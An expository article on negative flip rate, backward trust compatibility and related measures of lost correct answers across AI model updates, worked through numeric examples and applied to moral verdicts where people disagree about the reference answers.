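# Negative flip rates and backward-compatibility measures applied to AI moral verdicts across model versions

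## Why a better model can still give worse answers

Developers usually release a new version of an AI model because it scores higher on tests than the old one, but some individual answers still get worse. Machine learning researchers measure this loss in several ways, including the negative flip rate (the share of all test cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) and backward trust compatibility (the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right). They developed these measures, and training methods that reduce the loss, for tasks with a known correct answer, such as naming the object in a photograph. People now also ask AI models moral questions, and they disagree about the correct answers to many of them.

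In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether to push him. GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Four months later came o1-mini, which belongs to a line of models that spend more time reasoning before they answer and outperform GPT-4o in logic, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o answered "no" 89% of the time and never answered "yes". o1-mini answered "yes" 40.1% of the time and "no" 19.4%, and in the remaining replies it evaded the question or refused to answer.

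People disagree about whether "yes" is the worse answer here, but the answer clearly changed, and the newer model's higher test scores did not predict the change. Pfeffer and colleagues tested only two dilemmas, with one wording for each, so their result does not show how far the change extends to other cases.

### Versions, labels and accuracy

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model's outputs fit a body of examples. A version is one such set, fixed and released, such as the GPT-4o version dated 6 August 2024 in the footbridge test. When a developer trains again with more data or a different design, the parameters change, and the answers to particular questions can change too.

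A classifier is a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed list of categories. An input's label is the category that counts as correct for it. People often supply the labels, for example by looking at a photograph and writing "dog". Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the classifier's output matches the label, so a classifier that matches 850 out of 1,000 labels has an accuracy of 85%.

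The language models GPT-4o and o1-mini write free text, so a researcher who wants to count their answers must first turn the models into classifiers. The researcher starts with a moral case, which is a short description of a situation for the model to judge morally. The researcher fixes the wording, tells the model which answers it may give, and sorts each reply under one of them. That answer is the model's verdict, such as "permissible" or "wrong", or "yes" or "no" in the footbridge test. Pfeffer and colleagues also had the models state how many people would die, to check that they had not misread the dilemma.

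Some replies fall outside the set of expected answers. About 9% of GPT-4o's replies on the footbridge case did not answer the question directly, and a third of o1-mini's were refusals, probably caused by a filter against violent content. The treatment of such replies can change the result considerably. o1-mini's share of "yes" answers is 40.1% with the refusals counted and close to 60% without them. For multiple-choice questions, a cleaner method is to ignore the written reply and compare the scores the model assigns to the answer options, as Sheng and Lu (2026) do in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*.

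Measuring the accuracy of a set of verdicts requires a reference answer for each case, which determines whether a verdict counts as right or wrong. This answer is easy to supply for a photograph of a dog, but for a moral case somebody has to choose a source, such as the majority view in a survey, and the people surveyed may disagree with one another.

### Regression, and what an average hides

Software engineers call it a "regression" when an update breaks something that used to work. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to image classifiers. In its example, a new release of a photo-management program makes fewer mistakes overall but mislabels some old photos that the previous release labeled correctly. To the owner, each of those new errors feels like a step backward.

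Language models show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu compared successive releases of several openly available models, including Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, where the newer one was about four percentage points more accurate on average. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the older model gave the benchmark's answer, the blue whale, and the newer one answered the howler monkey. In a school arithmetic problem, a teacher gives 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, with 15 students in each class paying $15 apiece. The older model gave the correct weekly income of $7,425. The newer one gave $2,925, the total if only one weekday is counted along with Saturday.

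A case on which two versions give different verdicts is a flip. A negative flip goes away from the reference answer and a positive flip goes towards it. Average accuracy records only the difference between the two:

new accuracy − old accuracy = (positive flips − negative flips) ÷ cases tested

Suppose that accuracy on 1,000 cases rises from 80% to 85%. That gain could come from 50 positive flips and no negative ones, or from 200 positive flips and 150 negative ones. The second update corrects every old error but introduces 150 new ones. Someone who sees only the two averages cannot tell these updates apart, though a user would quickly notice the difference.

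Even two equally accurate models can disagree more than one might expect. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting values. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If those differences split evenly, replacing one model with the other turns 5.2% of all answers from right to wrong without improving overall accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 produced negative flips on 3% of images.

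Retraining a small, simple model can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020), Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues trained 25 pairs of basic credit-risk classifiers on identical data, changing only the randomness. The first and second models in each pair both averaged 70.5% accuracy, but the second still got wrong about 5.5% of the cases that the first had right.

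A new model can get wrong what its predecessor got right because standard training compares its output with the label, not with the previous version's answers. Training therefore doesn't favour a model that keeps the old right answers over an equally accurate one that gets some of those cases wrong.

### Users who have learned when to trust

An update that reduces the total number of errors can still cause harm, partly because people who work with a system learn where it is reliable. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, a plain-language account of the research, describes a doctor whose diagnostic model is 95% accurate and, in the doctor's experience, most helpful with older patients. An update raises accuracy to 98% but introduces new mistakes on those patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so he or she keeps trusting the model with older patients and may treat some of them wrongly.

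Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested whether this can happen in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). A shorter paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes the same experiment. They hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play a game of sorting boxes into "defective" and "not defective" with an AI assistant named Marvin. In each round, Marvin recommends a label for a box. The player can accept the recommendation or press "compute", which always finds the right label but earns nothing. Accepting a recommendation earns 4 cents if it is correct and costs 16 cents if it is wrong.

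Marvin began the game at 80% accuracy. At that rate, a player who accepts every recommendation breaks even (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), and so does a player who always computes. To make money, players had to learn where Marvin went wrong. They could do this because the errors fell on boxes with certain visible features, for example all boxes that were both blue and square. The correct labels were random, so players could not learn to judge the boxes themselves and could improve only by learning when to trust Marvin.

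The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75 the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time, and the update came in three kinds:

- **Same error boundary.** Marvin's errors went on falling on the kind of box that players already knew to avoid.
- **Compatible.** The region of error shrank, say from blue squares to small blue squares. Every recommendation that players had rightly learned to accept was still safe.
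- **Incompatible.** The region of error moved and took in boxes on which the old Marvin had been right.

Compatible updates raised team performance. Experienced players who received the incompatible update did worse than they would have done with the old 80% Marvin, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors and lost money while learning it. Yet the update had made Marvin better by any ordinary standard. A newcomer who accepted every recommendation would have earned a cent per round with the new version and nothing with the old one.

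The game is artificial, and some of its features probably make the effect easier to see. Few real models have errors that a user can describe in two words, and the penalty for wrongly trusting the model was four times the reward for rightly trusting it. The damage was also temporary, since performance settled again once players had relearned when Marvin makes mistakes. But where developers update often, the next version may arrive before users have adjusted to the current one.

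Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary training produces incompatible updates outside the game. For three prediction tasks, they trained one classifier on 200 examples and a successor on 5,000. The successor ranked cases better every time, but it never kept all of its predecessor's correct answers. The lowest share kept was 40%, for a simple model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital.

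### Software built around a model's habits

The other original reason is that other programs may depend on a model's output. Srivastava and colleagues imagine a finance department that checks expense receipts for fraud. A purchased model reads the text on each receipt, and a second program compares the company names with a blacklist of known fakes, such as "G00gle llc." with two zeros. The model's makers then retrain it on a larger and messier collection of handwriting. Its overall accuracy goes up, but it now tends to read zeros as the letter O. It reads the fake name as "Google llc.", which is not on the blacklist, so the receipt passes. The finance department has changed nothing and believes it has a better model.

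Engineers also write programs that correct for a model's known errors, and a correction tuned to the old errors may not catch new ones. Yan and colleagues say companies update trained models only sporadically because of this risk, even though researchers report steady improvements.

This rationale also applies to moral verdicts. A company might have a model judge whether messages between its users are "acceptable" or "wrong" and send the "wrong" ones to human reviewers. If it hired enough reviewers to handle the old version's verdicts, a new version with a different threshold would send them too many messages or too few, whether or not its verdicts were morally better. The downstream program depends on verdicts staying the same across versions, and checking that doesn't require knowing which verdicts are correct.

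### Moral advice comes without feedback

The argument from trust is harder to apply to moral verdicts. After each round of the box game, the screen showed players what they had won or lost, so anyone who had accepted Marvin's recommendation could tell whether it was right. Players learned about Marvin from that feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to break a promise to a friend usually never learns whether the answer was correct.

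Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how feedback affects people's reliance on an AI assistant. Participants discussed reasoning questions, mostly from physics, probability and logic, with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for right or wrong answers. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that information, they did not favor the accurate assistant, following it 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. These questions had right answers, so participants could in principle have spotted the assistant's errors. Jones and colleagues note that feedback may be unavailable for interpersonal and political questions that are never settled.

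People ask chatbots for moral advice anyway. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of real chatbot use, describes users who asked whether they were "doing the right thing" about money, dating or careers, and who often adopted the chatbot's standards. It is less clear how far such advice changes what people do. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) found that the advice shifted people's moral judgments more than they realised. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed how much of a £97 lottery prize to give to charity. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than a human adviser, but their donations did not differ significantly from those of people who had received no advice.

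A user may not notice that the adviser has changed. Pfeffer and colleagues point out that people come to trust the ChatGPT brand, whichever version answers, and tend to assume that updates are improvements. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) found the same assumption among participants who corrected a game-playing program and then judged its updated version, although the instructions had warned them that an update could make it worse. Participants judged the update more accurately after watching both versions play a board on which their scores differed most, but two opposite verdicts on the footbridge dilemma have no scores to compare.

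So a user of moral advice can hardly form the kind of trust that Marvin's players had, which rested on a record of right and wrong recommendations. At most, the user learns what the model tends to say. An update can upset that expectation too, but the existing measures count lost correct answers, not upset expectations, so using them requires knowing which answers were correct. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, raises this difficulty for medicine, where doctors have no agreed definition of or test for sepsis, which makes it hard to assess how compatible an update to a sepsis model is. The difficulty is at least as great for moral cases on which people disagree, so it is unclear whether the measures still work there.

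Compatibility training methods penalise a new version for losing answers that the old one had right, or simply for departing from the old one. This is useful when the old answers deserve keeping. But developers sometimes want a moral verdict to change because they have come to think the old version was too harsh, too permissive or just mistaken. In those cases, training for compatibility could hold back the change they want.

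## The measures and how they are computed

To compute these measures, a researcher runs both versions on the same cases and checks every verdict against the reference answer. Take 1,000 moral cases with two possible verdicts, "permissible" and "wrong", and suppose that everyone accepts the reference answers. The old version is right on 820 cases and the new one on 850, with 40 negative flips and 70 positive flips between them. Each case then belongs in one of four cells:

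| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 780 | 40 (negative flips) | 820 |
| **Old version wrong** | 70 (positive flips) | 110 | 180 |
| **Total** | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

All the measures come from this table, and they differ mainly in what they divide by.

### Flips as a share of all cases

Yan and colleagues introduced the negative flip rate (NFR) for image classifiers. The positive flip rate is the same measure for positive flips, and churn is the share of cases on which the two versions differ at all.

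NFR = negative flips ÷ all cases = 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4.0%

positive flip rate = positive flips ÷ all cases = 70 ÷ 1,000 = 7.0%

churn = cases with different verdicts ÷ all cases = 110 ÷ 1,000 = 11.0%

With only two possible verdicts, every changed verdict is either a negative or a positive flip, so churn is the sum of the two rates. The gain in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus NFR, here 7.0% − 4.0% = 3.0 percentage points.

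The two rates can largely cancel out. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) examined a model that answers questions about images, before and after further training to make it decline unanswerable ones. On 5,626 answerable questions, one training method lowered accuracy by only 0.37 percentage points, because the model lost 62 right answers but corrected 41 errors.

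An NFR of 4.0% means that a case picked at random from the 1,000 has a 1 in 25 chance of being one that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. But the rate doesn't show how many cases the old version got right. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) measured NFR for several updates of openly available language models, after training each version on the task being tested. On school arithmetic problems, the small model Phi 1 solved 3.4% and its successor Phi 1.5 solved 30.0%. The NFR was 2.0%, the lowest in any of their accuracy tests. Yet Phi 1.5 failed on 59% of the problems that Phi 1 had solved (2.0 out of 3.4).

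### Shares of the old right answers and of the new errors

Backward trust compatibility (BTC) avoids this problem by dividing by the old version's right answers. Bansal and colleagues defined it in 2019 as the "compatibility score". Srivastava and colleagues renamed it a year later and added backward error compatibility (BEC), the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made.

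BTC = both right ÷ old version right = 780 ÷ 820 = 95.1%

BEC = both wrong ÷ new version wrong = 110 ÷ 150 = 73.3%

Anyone who knows the NFR and the two accuracies can work out both:

BTC = 1 − NFR ÷ old accuracy = 1 − 0.040 ÷ 0.82 = 95.1%

BEC = 1 − NFR ÷ new error rate = 1 − 0.040 ÷ 0.15 = 73.3%

The Phi update on arithmetic has a BTC of about 41%, which shows what happened to the old model's correct answers much better than its NFR of 2.0% does.

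BTC is still an average over all the cases the old version got right, including those nobody relied on. Bansal and colleagues also defined compatibility for a single user. An update is "locally compatible" if the new version is right wherever the old version was right and the user trusted it. BTC can be high even when an update is far from locally compatible for some users. Suppose that 100 of the 820 cases concern broken promises and that all 40 negative flips fall among them. A user who asks only about promises keeps 60% of the right answers, although BTC for the whole set is 95.1%. Bansal and colleagues chose BTC because a developer with many users can hardly track what each of them trusts.

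BEC instead measures the share of the new version's errors that occur on cases the old version also got wrong. In the example, this share is 73.3%, and the other 26.7% of errors are new. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, report the share of errors that are new, which they call "negative flip impact" and compute as NFR divided by the new version's error rate. They use it because NFR can never exceed the new version's error rate, so a very accurate model will have a low NFR even if most of its errors are new.

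Their results show that the same update can look better or worse depending on the unit and the denominator. They replaced one program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences with another. When they counted whole sentences, the NFR was 3.8%, and negative flips made up 11% of the new program's errors. When they counted single words, the NFR was 2.1%, but negative flips made up 26% of the errors. Moral cases raise the same issue if a researcher can either score a case as a whole or split it into separate questions, such as who acted wrongly and whether anyone deserves blame.

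### Comparison with independent errors

Yan and colleagues proposed relative NFR to compare updates between models of different accuracy. It divides NFR by the rate one would expect if the two versions' errors had nothing to do with each other:

relative NFR = NFR ÷ (old accuracy × new error rate) = 0.040 ÷ (0.82 × 0.15) = 32.5%

The new version is wrong on 15% of all cases. If its errors were independent of the old version's, it would also be wrong on 15% of the 820 cases that the old version got right, which is 123 cases. It is actually wrong on 40 of them, which is 32.5% of the number expected under independence.

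In the image experiments, relative NFR helped to explain why a larger network had a lower NFR. When Yan and colleagues trained the same network design, ResNet-18, twice on the same data, they found an NFR of 6.4% and a relative NFR of 30.5%. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger and more accurate ResNet-50 gave an NFR of 4.9% and a relative NFR of 27.1%. NFR was about a quarter lower, but relative NFR was only about a tenth lower, so most of the apparent improvement came from the larger network making fewer errors of any kind.

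Independence is a baseline for comparison, and nobody expects the errors of real versions to be independent. Models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same cases, and Yan and colleagues give this as the reason the relative rates they report always stayed below 100%. A rate above 100% is possible in principle and would mean that the new version is more likely to err on cases the old one got right than on cases the old one got wrong.

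Relative NFR is a poor measure of the damage to users. If both versions are poor, the expected rate is high, so relative NFR can be a modest percentage even when many correct answers are lost.

### How the figures move

Changing one thing at a time in the 1,000-case example shows what each measure responds to:

| | Change in accuracy | NFR | BTC | BEC | Relative NFR | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
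| The example as given | +3.0 points | 4.0% | 95.1% | 73.3% | 32.5% | 11.0% |
| New version corrects 60 more old errors | +9.0 points | 4.0% | 95.1% | 55.6% | 54.2% | 17.0% |
| Test includes 1,000 more cases that both versions get right | +1.5 points | 2.0% | 97.8% | 73.3% | 29.3% | 5.5% |
| Errors are independent | +3.0 points | 12.3% | 85.0% | 18.0% | 100% | 27.6% |
| New version is a copy of the old | 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

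In the second row, the new version corrects 60 more errors and adds no negative flips, so it is the better update. NFR and BTC don't change, but BEC falls and relative NFR rises, and people normally read both as signs of a worse update. Both measures shift because their formulas divide by the new version's errors. With 90 errors instead of 150, the same 40 negative flips make up a larger share. A developer who corrects a model's mistaken moral verdicts will therefore see BEC fall.

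In the third row, adding 1,000 easy test cases halves NFR and leaves BEC unchanged, although the models are the same. A moral test made up mostly of settled cases can yield a low NFR even if the new version has changed many verdicts on contested ones. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, mention the option of compiling the test set from critical use cases. This makes the rate more informative about those cases but less comparable with rates others report.

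An exact copy of the old version, as in the last row, gets a perfect result on every compatibility measure but corrects nothing. Yan and colleagues make this point about NFR, which is why they aimed to reduce errors and negative flips together. The measures track what an update loses relative to the old version. None of them improves when the update corrects old errors, and BEC is higher when more of those errors remain. Choosing an update by these measures alone therefore favours the most conservative one.

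An update can have an NFR of zero without correcting any errors, even if it isn't a copy of the old model. Zhang built a filter that can only replace a model's answer with "none of the above". At its strictest setting, it lost none of the model's right answers to the 5,626 answerable questions, so its NFR was zero, but it could not correct any of the wrong ones. The filter did raise the share of unanswerable questions that the model correctly declined from 54.6% to 61.9%. NFR on the answerable questions reflects neither this benefit nor the uncorrected errors.

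Whether the update in the original example is good depends on how bad it is to lose a right answer compared with how good it is to correct a wrong one, and NFR does not include this weighting. With 70 corrections and 40 losses, the update is an overall improvement if one loss is less than 1.75 times as bad as one correction is good. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) makes this ratio explicit. It considers a company that stores a model's predictions for a large collection of unlabeled images and must decide which ones to replace whenever a better model arrives. The paper's rule estimates how probable each label is and replaces the stored label only if the new one is more probable by a chosen factor. A factor of 10, for instance, strongly protects old answers but also keeps more old errors.

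A single ratio would probably be too crude for moral verdicts. Wrongly approving of a white lie and wrongly approving of a beating each count as one negative flip, but few people would give them the same weight.

### More than two verdicts

If a model can answer "it depends" as well as "permissible" or "wrong", a new version can replace one incorrect answer with another, which is impossible with only two verdicts. Suppose the reference answer to a case is "permissible", the old version answered "wrong" and the new one answers "it depends". The verdict has flipped, but neither from correct to incorrect nor from incorrect to correct, so the negative flip rate (NFR) and the positive flip rate both exclude it.

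Träuble and colleagues assign such a change a cost of zero, on the reasoning that the answer was wrong before and still is. Echterhoff and colleagues disagree. A user may have worked out how to cope with a model's usual mistake, and a new mistake upsets that arrangement. If an update can't improve an answer, they argue, it should at least leave the user with the behaviour he or she expects. They therefore propose an extended rate for questions with several answer options:

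extended NFR = cases where the new version is wrong and differs from the old version ÷ all cases

The definition doesn't require the old version to have been right, but with only two possible verdicts this makes no difference. If the new version is wrong and the old one answered differently, the old one must have given the other verdict, which is the reference answer. So every case counted is an ordinary negative flip, and the extended rate in the 1,000-case example is also 4.0%.

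Suppose both versions can also answer "it depends" and the totals in the four cells stay the same. In 25 of the 110 cases that both versions get wrong, the two wrong verdicts differ. NFR is still 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4.0%. The extended rate is (40 + 25) ÷ 1,000, or 6.5%, and churn is (40 + 70 + 25) ÷ 1,000, or 13.5%. In general, the extended rate equals churn minus the positive flip rate, because it counts every change that doesn't end on the reference answer.

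The case for counting these changes is fairly strong where other software depends on the verdicts. If a program sends every "it depends" to human reviewers, their workload grows when "wrong" often changes to "it depends", even though both verdicts were mistaken. The case is less clear for an individual seeking advice. One could argue that the new version has partly improved, because "it depends" is closer than "wrong" to the reference answer, "permissible". The extended rate counts the change as a full loss, the same as a change from "permissible" to "wrong". Neither measure accounts for how close a mistaken verdict is to the reference answer.

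Echterhoff and colleagues point out that a count of right and wrong answers also misses cases where a model switches from one acceptable answer to another. Such switches would be common in moral cases for which a researcher accepts, say, both "permissible" and "it depends", and users would still notice the different advice.

The measures have also been adapted to free text, such as conversation summaries, which has no list of options. Each output is scored by its similarity to a reference text, and the old version's score is subtracted from the new one's. The share of cases with a negative difference replaces NFR, and the share with a positive difference replaces the positive flip rate. Two more measures give the average size of the losses and of the gains.

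The results are easy to misread without those averages. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, the mean similarity score for summaries hardly changed (from 32.1 to 32.3), but 49% of the summaries scored lower than before. Any drop, however small, counts as a "negative flip", so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that many summaries became noticeably worse.

The similarity score in this experiment measures how many words the output and the reference have in common. That would be a bad choice for moral advice, because "it is permissible" and "it is not permissible" share three words but give opposite verdicts. Echterhoff and colleagues leave the choice of score open and mention using another model as the judge, but the result would then depend on that model's moral judgment.

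### What researchers have found with these measures

The early results came from small updates to simple models. Yan and colleagues' two equally accurate ResNet-152 networks differed on 10.4% of images. Halving that figure gives an NFR of 5.2%, which corresponds to a BTC of about 93% and a relative NFR of about 31%. The halving is valid only if one network was right and the other wrong on each of those images. If the 10.4% also includes images that both networks mislabeled in different ways, the true NFR is lower.

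Srivastava and colleagues' retrained credit-risk models had a BTC of 94.5%, close to that of the two image networks. But the credit-risk models were less accurate, at 70.5%, so they had more room for new errors. Their relative NFR works out to only about 19%. By that measure, their errors overlapped considerably more than those of the image networks.

Xie and colleagues applied the measure to language tasks in 2021. They trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Changing only the random starting point produced an NFR between 2.3% and 4.2% on the four tasks in their main results. Larger updates did not reliably lower the NFR. On matching duplicate questions, switching to a bigger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points but produced an NFR of 2.8%, about eight times the gain.

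Echterhoff and colleagues found larger negative flip rates (NFRs) in later models. On a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, Llama 1 was 72.7% accurate and Llama 2 was 72.9%, but the NFR was 10.3%. Across the updates they studied, NFR tended to be higher when accuracy improved little. Two versions with nearly equal accuracy can therefore have a substantial NFR, though some of it may reflect ordinary variation that would also appear if the same model answered twice.

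The broadest recent comparison, by Sheng and Lu (August 2026), covers five updates, each within a single model family (two of Qwen and one each of Llama, Mistral and Gemma). It uses six benchmarks, two each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, and none of them tests moral judgment. A sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, served as a contrast because the new model was much stronger. The models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and they answered without extended reasoning.

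Sheng and Lu define "negative flip rate" differently. They divide by the number of cases the old version got right, so their figure is 1 minus BTC. In the 1,000-case example the two definitions give 4.9% and 4.0%, a small difference that grows when the old version is often wrong. The update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, by 2.1 points, but it also turned 365 of 1,245 right answers into wrong ones. The negative flip rate is 29.3% by Sheng and Lu's definition and 12.2% by Yan and colleagues' definition, which divides by all 3,000 questions.

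On the same benchmark, each of the five updated models got wrong between 25% and 30% of the questions its old version had answered correctly. This was true of Llama, whose accuracy fell slightly, and of Gemma, whose accuracy rose by 14 points. The share varied much more across the other benchmarks, from 2.6% for one update on school arithmetic to 55.2% for another on harder mathematics.

They mainly asked whether it was possible to predict negative flips, the answers that were right before the update and wrong after it. They began with the new model's confidence, which for multiple choice is the probability it assigns to its chosen option. They then tested whether adding another signal, such as how much the update had changed the probabilities of the words in an answer, improved the prediction. Each method's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier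 than a randomly chosen answer that stayed right, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

No signal was best in every test. On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone scored between 0.82 and 0.85, and the other predictive signals seldom added much. Comparing the two versions' probabilities helped more often on harder mathematics and on programming, though in mathematics it helped for only three of the five updates. For the Gemma update on one programming benchmark, confidence scored 0.42, worse than chance. Low confidence in the old answer was associated with negative flips on multiple-choice questions, but the association was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in programming.

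Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. One of three trials showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points. This method fixes some negative flips but also loses some of the new version's corrections.

Confidence scored well on MMLU-Pro only among questions that the old version got right, and a researcher needs the answer key to identify them. Across all questions, it scored only 0.59 to 0.63. A direct measure of how much the update changed the probabilities of the answer options also identified negative flips better among questions that the old version got right. It scored 0.94 to 1.00 on those questions, because any changed answer was a new error. Across all questions it scored 0.67 to 0.77, because a changed answer could also correct an error or replace one error with another.

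## Scoring flips against people who disagree

Researchers usually get reference answers for moral cases by asking people. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the answers of experts or paid online workers. Researchers checked whether a judgment was reasonable, regardless of whether it matched a particular reference, in only 10 papers.

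People often disagree, and some datasets keep every vote. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from an online forum where users describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. It holds 51,776 judgments on 1,618 dilemmas, or about 32 per dilemma. Near-even splits among commenters are about as common as near-unanimous verdicts. Another dataset, Moca, has 25 yes-or-no answers to each moral story. To study disagreement, *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) generally keeps only questions on which neither answer received more than 70% of the votes.

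A researcher with such votes can take the majority verdict as the reference, count every vote, use a separate reference for each group or user, or accept several verdicts as right. Each choice fits a different account of what makes a moral verdict correct, and the choice can change the result for the same update. In the 1,000-case example, the new version had 40 negative flips and 70 positive ones. Suppose the reference answers were majority verdicts, and the majorities varied in size:

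| | 90% hold the reference answer | 55% hold the reference answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negative flips** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Positive flips** | 20 | 50 | 70 |

On 80 of the 110 flips, nearly half of the people asked would call a negative flip positive, or a positive one negative.

### The majority verdict

With majority verdicts as reference answers, the formula for the negative flip rate (NFR) is the ordinary one:

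majority NFR = cases where the old version gave the majority verdict and the new version does not ÷ all cases = 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4.0%

As before, the positive flip rate is 7.0% and the gain is 3.0 percentage points.

This choice suits the view that each moral question has one true answer, which people know imperfectly. On this view, the best reason to trust a majority is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If people err independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority is more reliable than any one person, and its reliability grows with the size of the group. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of 25 people is right about 85% of the time.

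Real panels are often much smaller. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had three people judge each of 500 cases from a moral benchmark called ETHICS. They treat the majority label as a "pragmatic comparison point", not as moral truth. A panel of three finds the population's majority view 97% of the time when the population splits 90 to 10, but only 57% of the time when it splits 55 to 45. Even a panel of 25 finds it only about 69% of the time in the closer split. If a researcher drew three people for every case in the example, the expected NFR would be 4.9% and the expected positive flip rate 6.1%. The apparent gain would fall from 3.0 points to 1.2, although the models and the population's views were the same.

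Asking more people doesn't remove every difficulty. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022) points out that majority voting takes away the voice of under-represented groups, such as older people among online workers. Snoswell and colleagues add that a majority's combined judgments can be inconsistent. Suppose three people judge a broken promise:

- Anna thinks the promise was binding and there was no excuse for breaking it, so breaking it was wrong.
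- Ben thinks the promise was binding but there was a good excuse, so breaking it was not wrong.
- Carla thinks there was no excuse but the promise was never binding, so breaking it was not wrong.

Two of the three people say the promise was binding, two say there was no excuse, and two say breaking it was not wrong. A model that matches the majority on all three questions gets a perfect score for an incoherent position. If a new version answers coherently, it must disagree with the majority on at least one question, and that disagreement counts as a negative flip.

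A researcher can avoid some of this trouble by reporting an NFR for settled cases alone. Suppose that at least 90% of people agree on 600 of the 1,000 cases:

settled NFR = negative flips on settled cases ÷ all settled cases = 10 ÷ 600 = 1.7%

The positive flip rate on these cases is 3.3%. On the 400 contested cases, the two rates are 7.5% and 12.5%. The 10 negative flips on settled cases are the strongest evidence that the update made something worse, and a developer could read them one by one. But the rate on settled cases leaves out the contested cases, where Russo and colleagues presume people depend most on moral advice.

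### Mistakes in the reference answers

If there is one true answer to each case, some majority verdicts will be wrong. With only two possible verdicts, it is easy to work out what random mistakes do to the NFR. Let e be the chance that a reference answer is wrong, and assume that it is the same for every case and unrelated to the models' verdicts. A wrong reference answer makes a real negative flip look positive and a real positive flip look negative. The researcher therefore counts a share 1 − e of the real negative flips and, by mistake, a share e of the real positive ones:

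observed NFR = (1 − e) × NFR + e × positive flip rate

If the true negative and positive flip rates are 4.0% and 7.0%, and one reference answer in ten is wrong, the observed NFR is 0.9 × 4.0% + 0.1 × 7.0% = 4.3%. The observed positive flip rate is 6.7%, so the gain looks like 2.4 points instead of 3.0. In general, if a share e of the reference answers is wrong at random, the observed gain is the true gain multiplied by 1 − 2e. When e reaches 50%, the reference answers are no better than coin tosses, and both observed rates equal 5.5%, half of the churn.

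The same mistakes in the reference answers raise backward error compatibility (BEC) from 73.3% to 80.5%. When both versions are right and the reference answer is wrong, BEC counts the case as a shared error. Poor reference answers can therefore make an update look worse by NFR and better by BEC.

A researcher who knows e can undo its effect:

NFR = [(1 − e) × observed NFR − e × observed positive flip rate] ÷ (1 − 2e)

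With the figures above, this gives (0.9 × 4.3% − 0.1 × 6.7%) ÷ 0.8 = 4.0%, the true rate. To estimate how often annotators err, researchers can use a family of methods that Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, trace back to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. These methods assume that each item has one hidden true label, treat disagreement as noise around it, and estimate each annotator's reliability from the pattern of votes. (Wrong labels in the training data are a separate problem. Srivastava and colleagues found that a larger but noisier training set could raise accuracy while making backward compatibility worse.)

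Moral disagreement often isn't just the result of carelessness. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators answered several questions about the same 100 everyday dilemmas. Kappa measures their agreement, with 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.92 on what would benefit the person described, but only 0.32 to 0.36 on which action was preferable. Careless annotators would probably have disagreed on both questions. Someone who believes in one moral truth could reply that the second question is just harder, and we can't tell from the annotators' answers whether it is.

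Shared error is a more serious problem for the correction, which relies on disagreement to detect error. Random mistakes cause disagreement because different people make them on different cases. When nearly everyone makes the same mistake, they agree, and the correction detects almost none of the error. A survey in a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery would have produced consistent, confident and badly mistaken reference answers.

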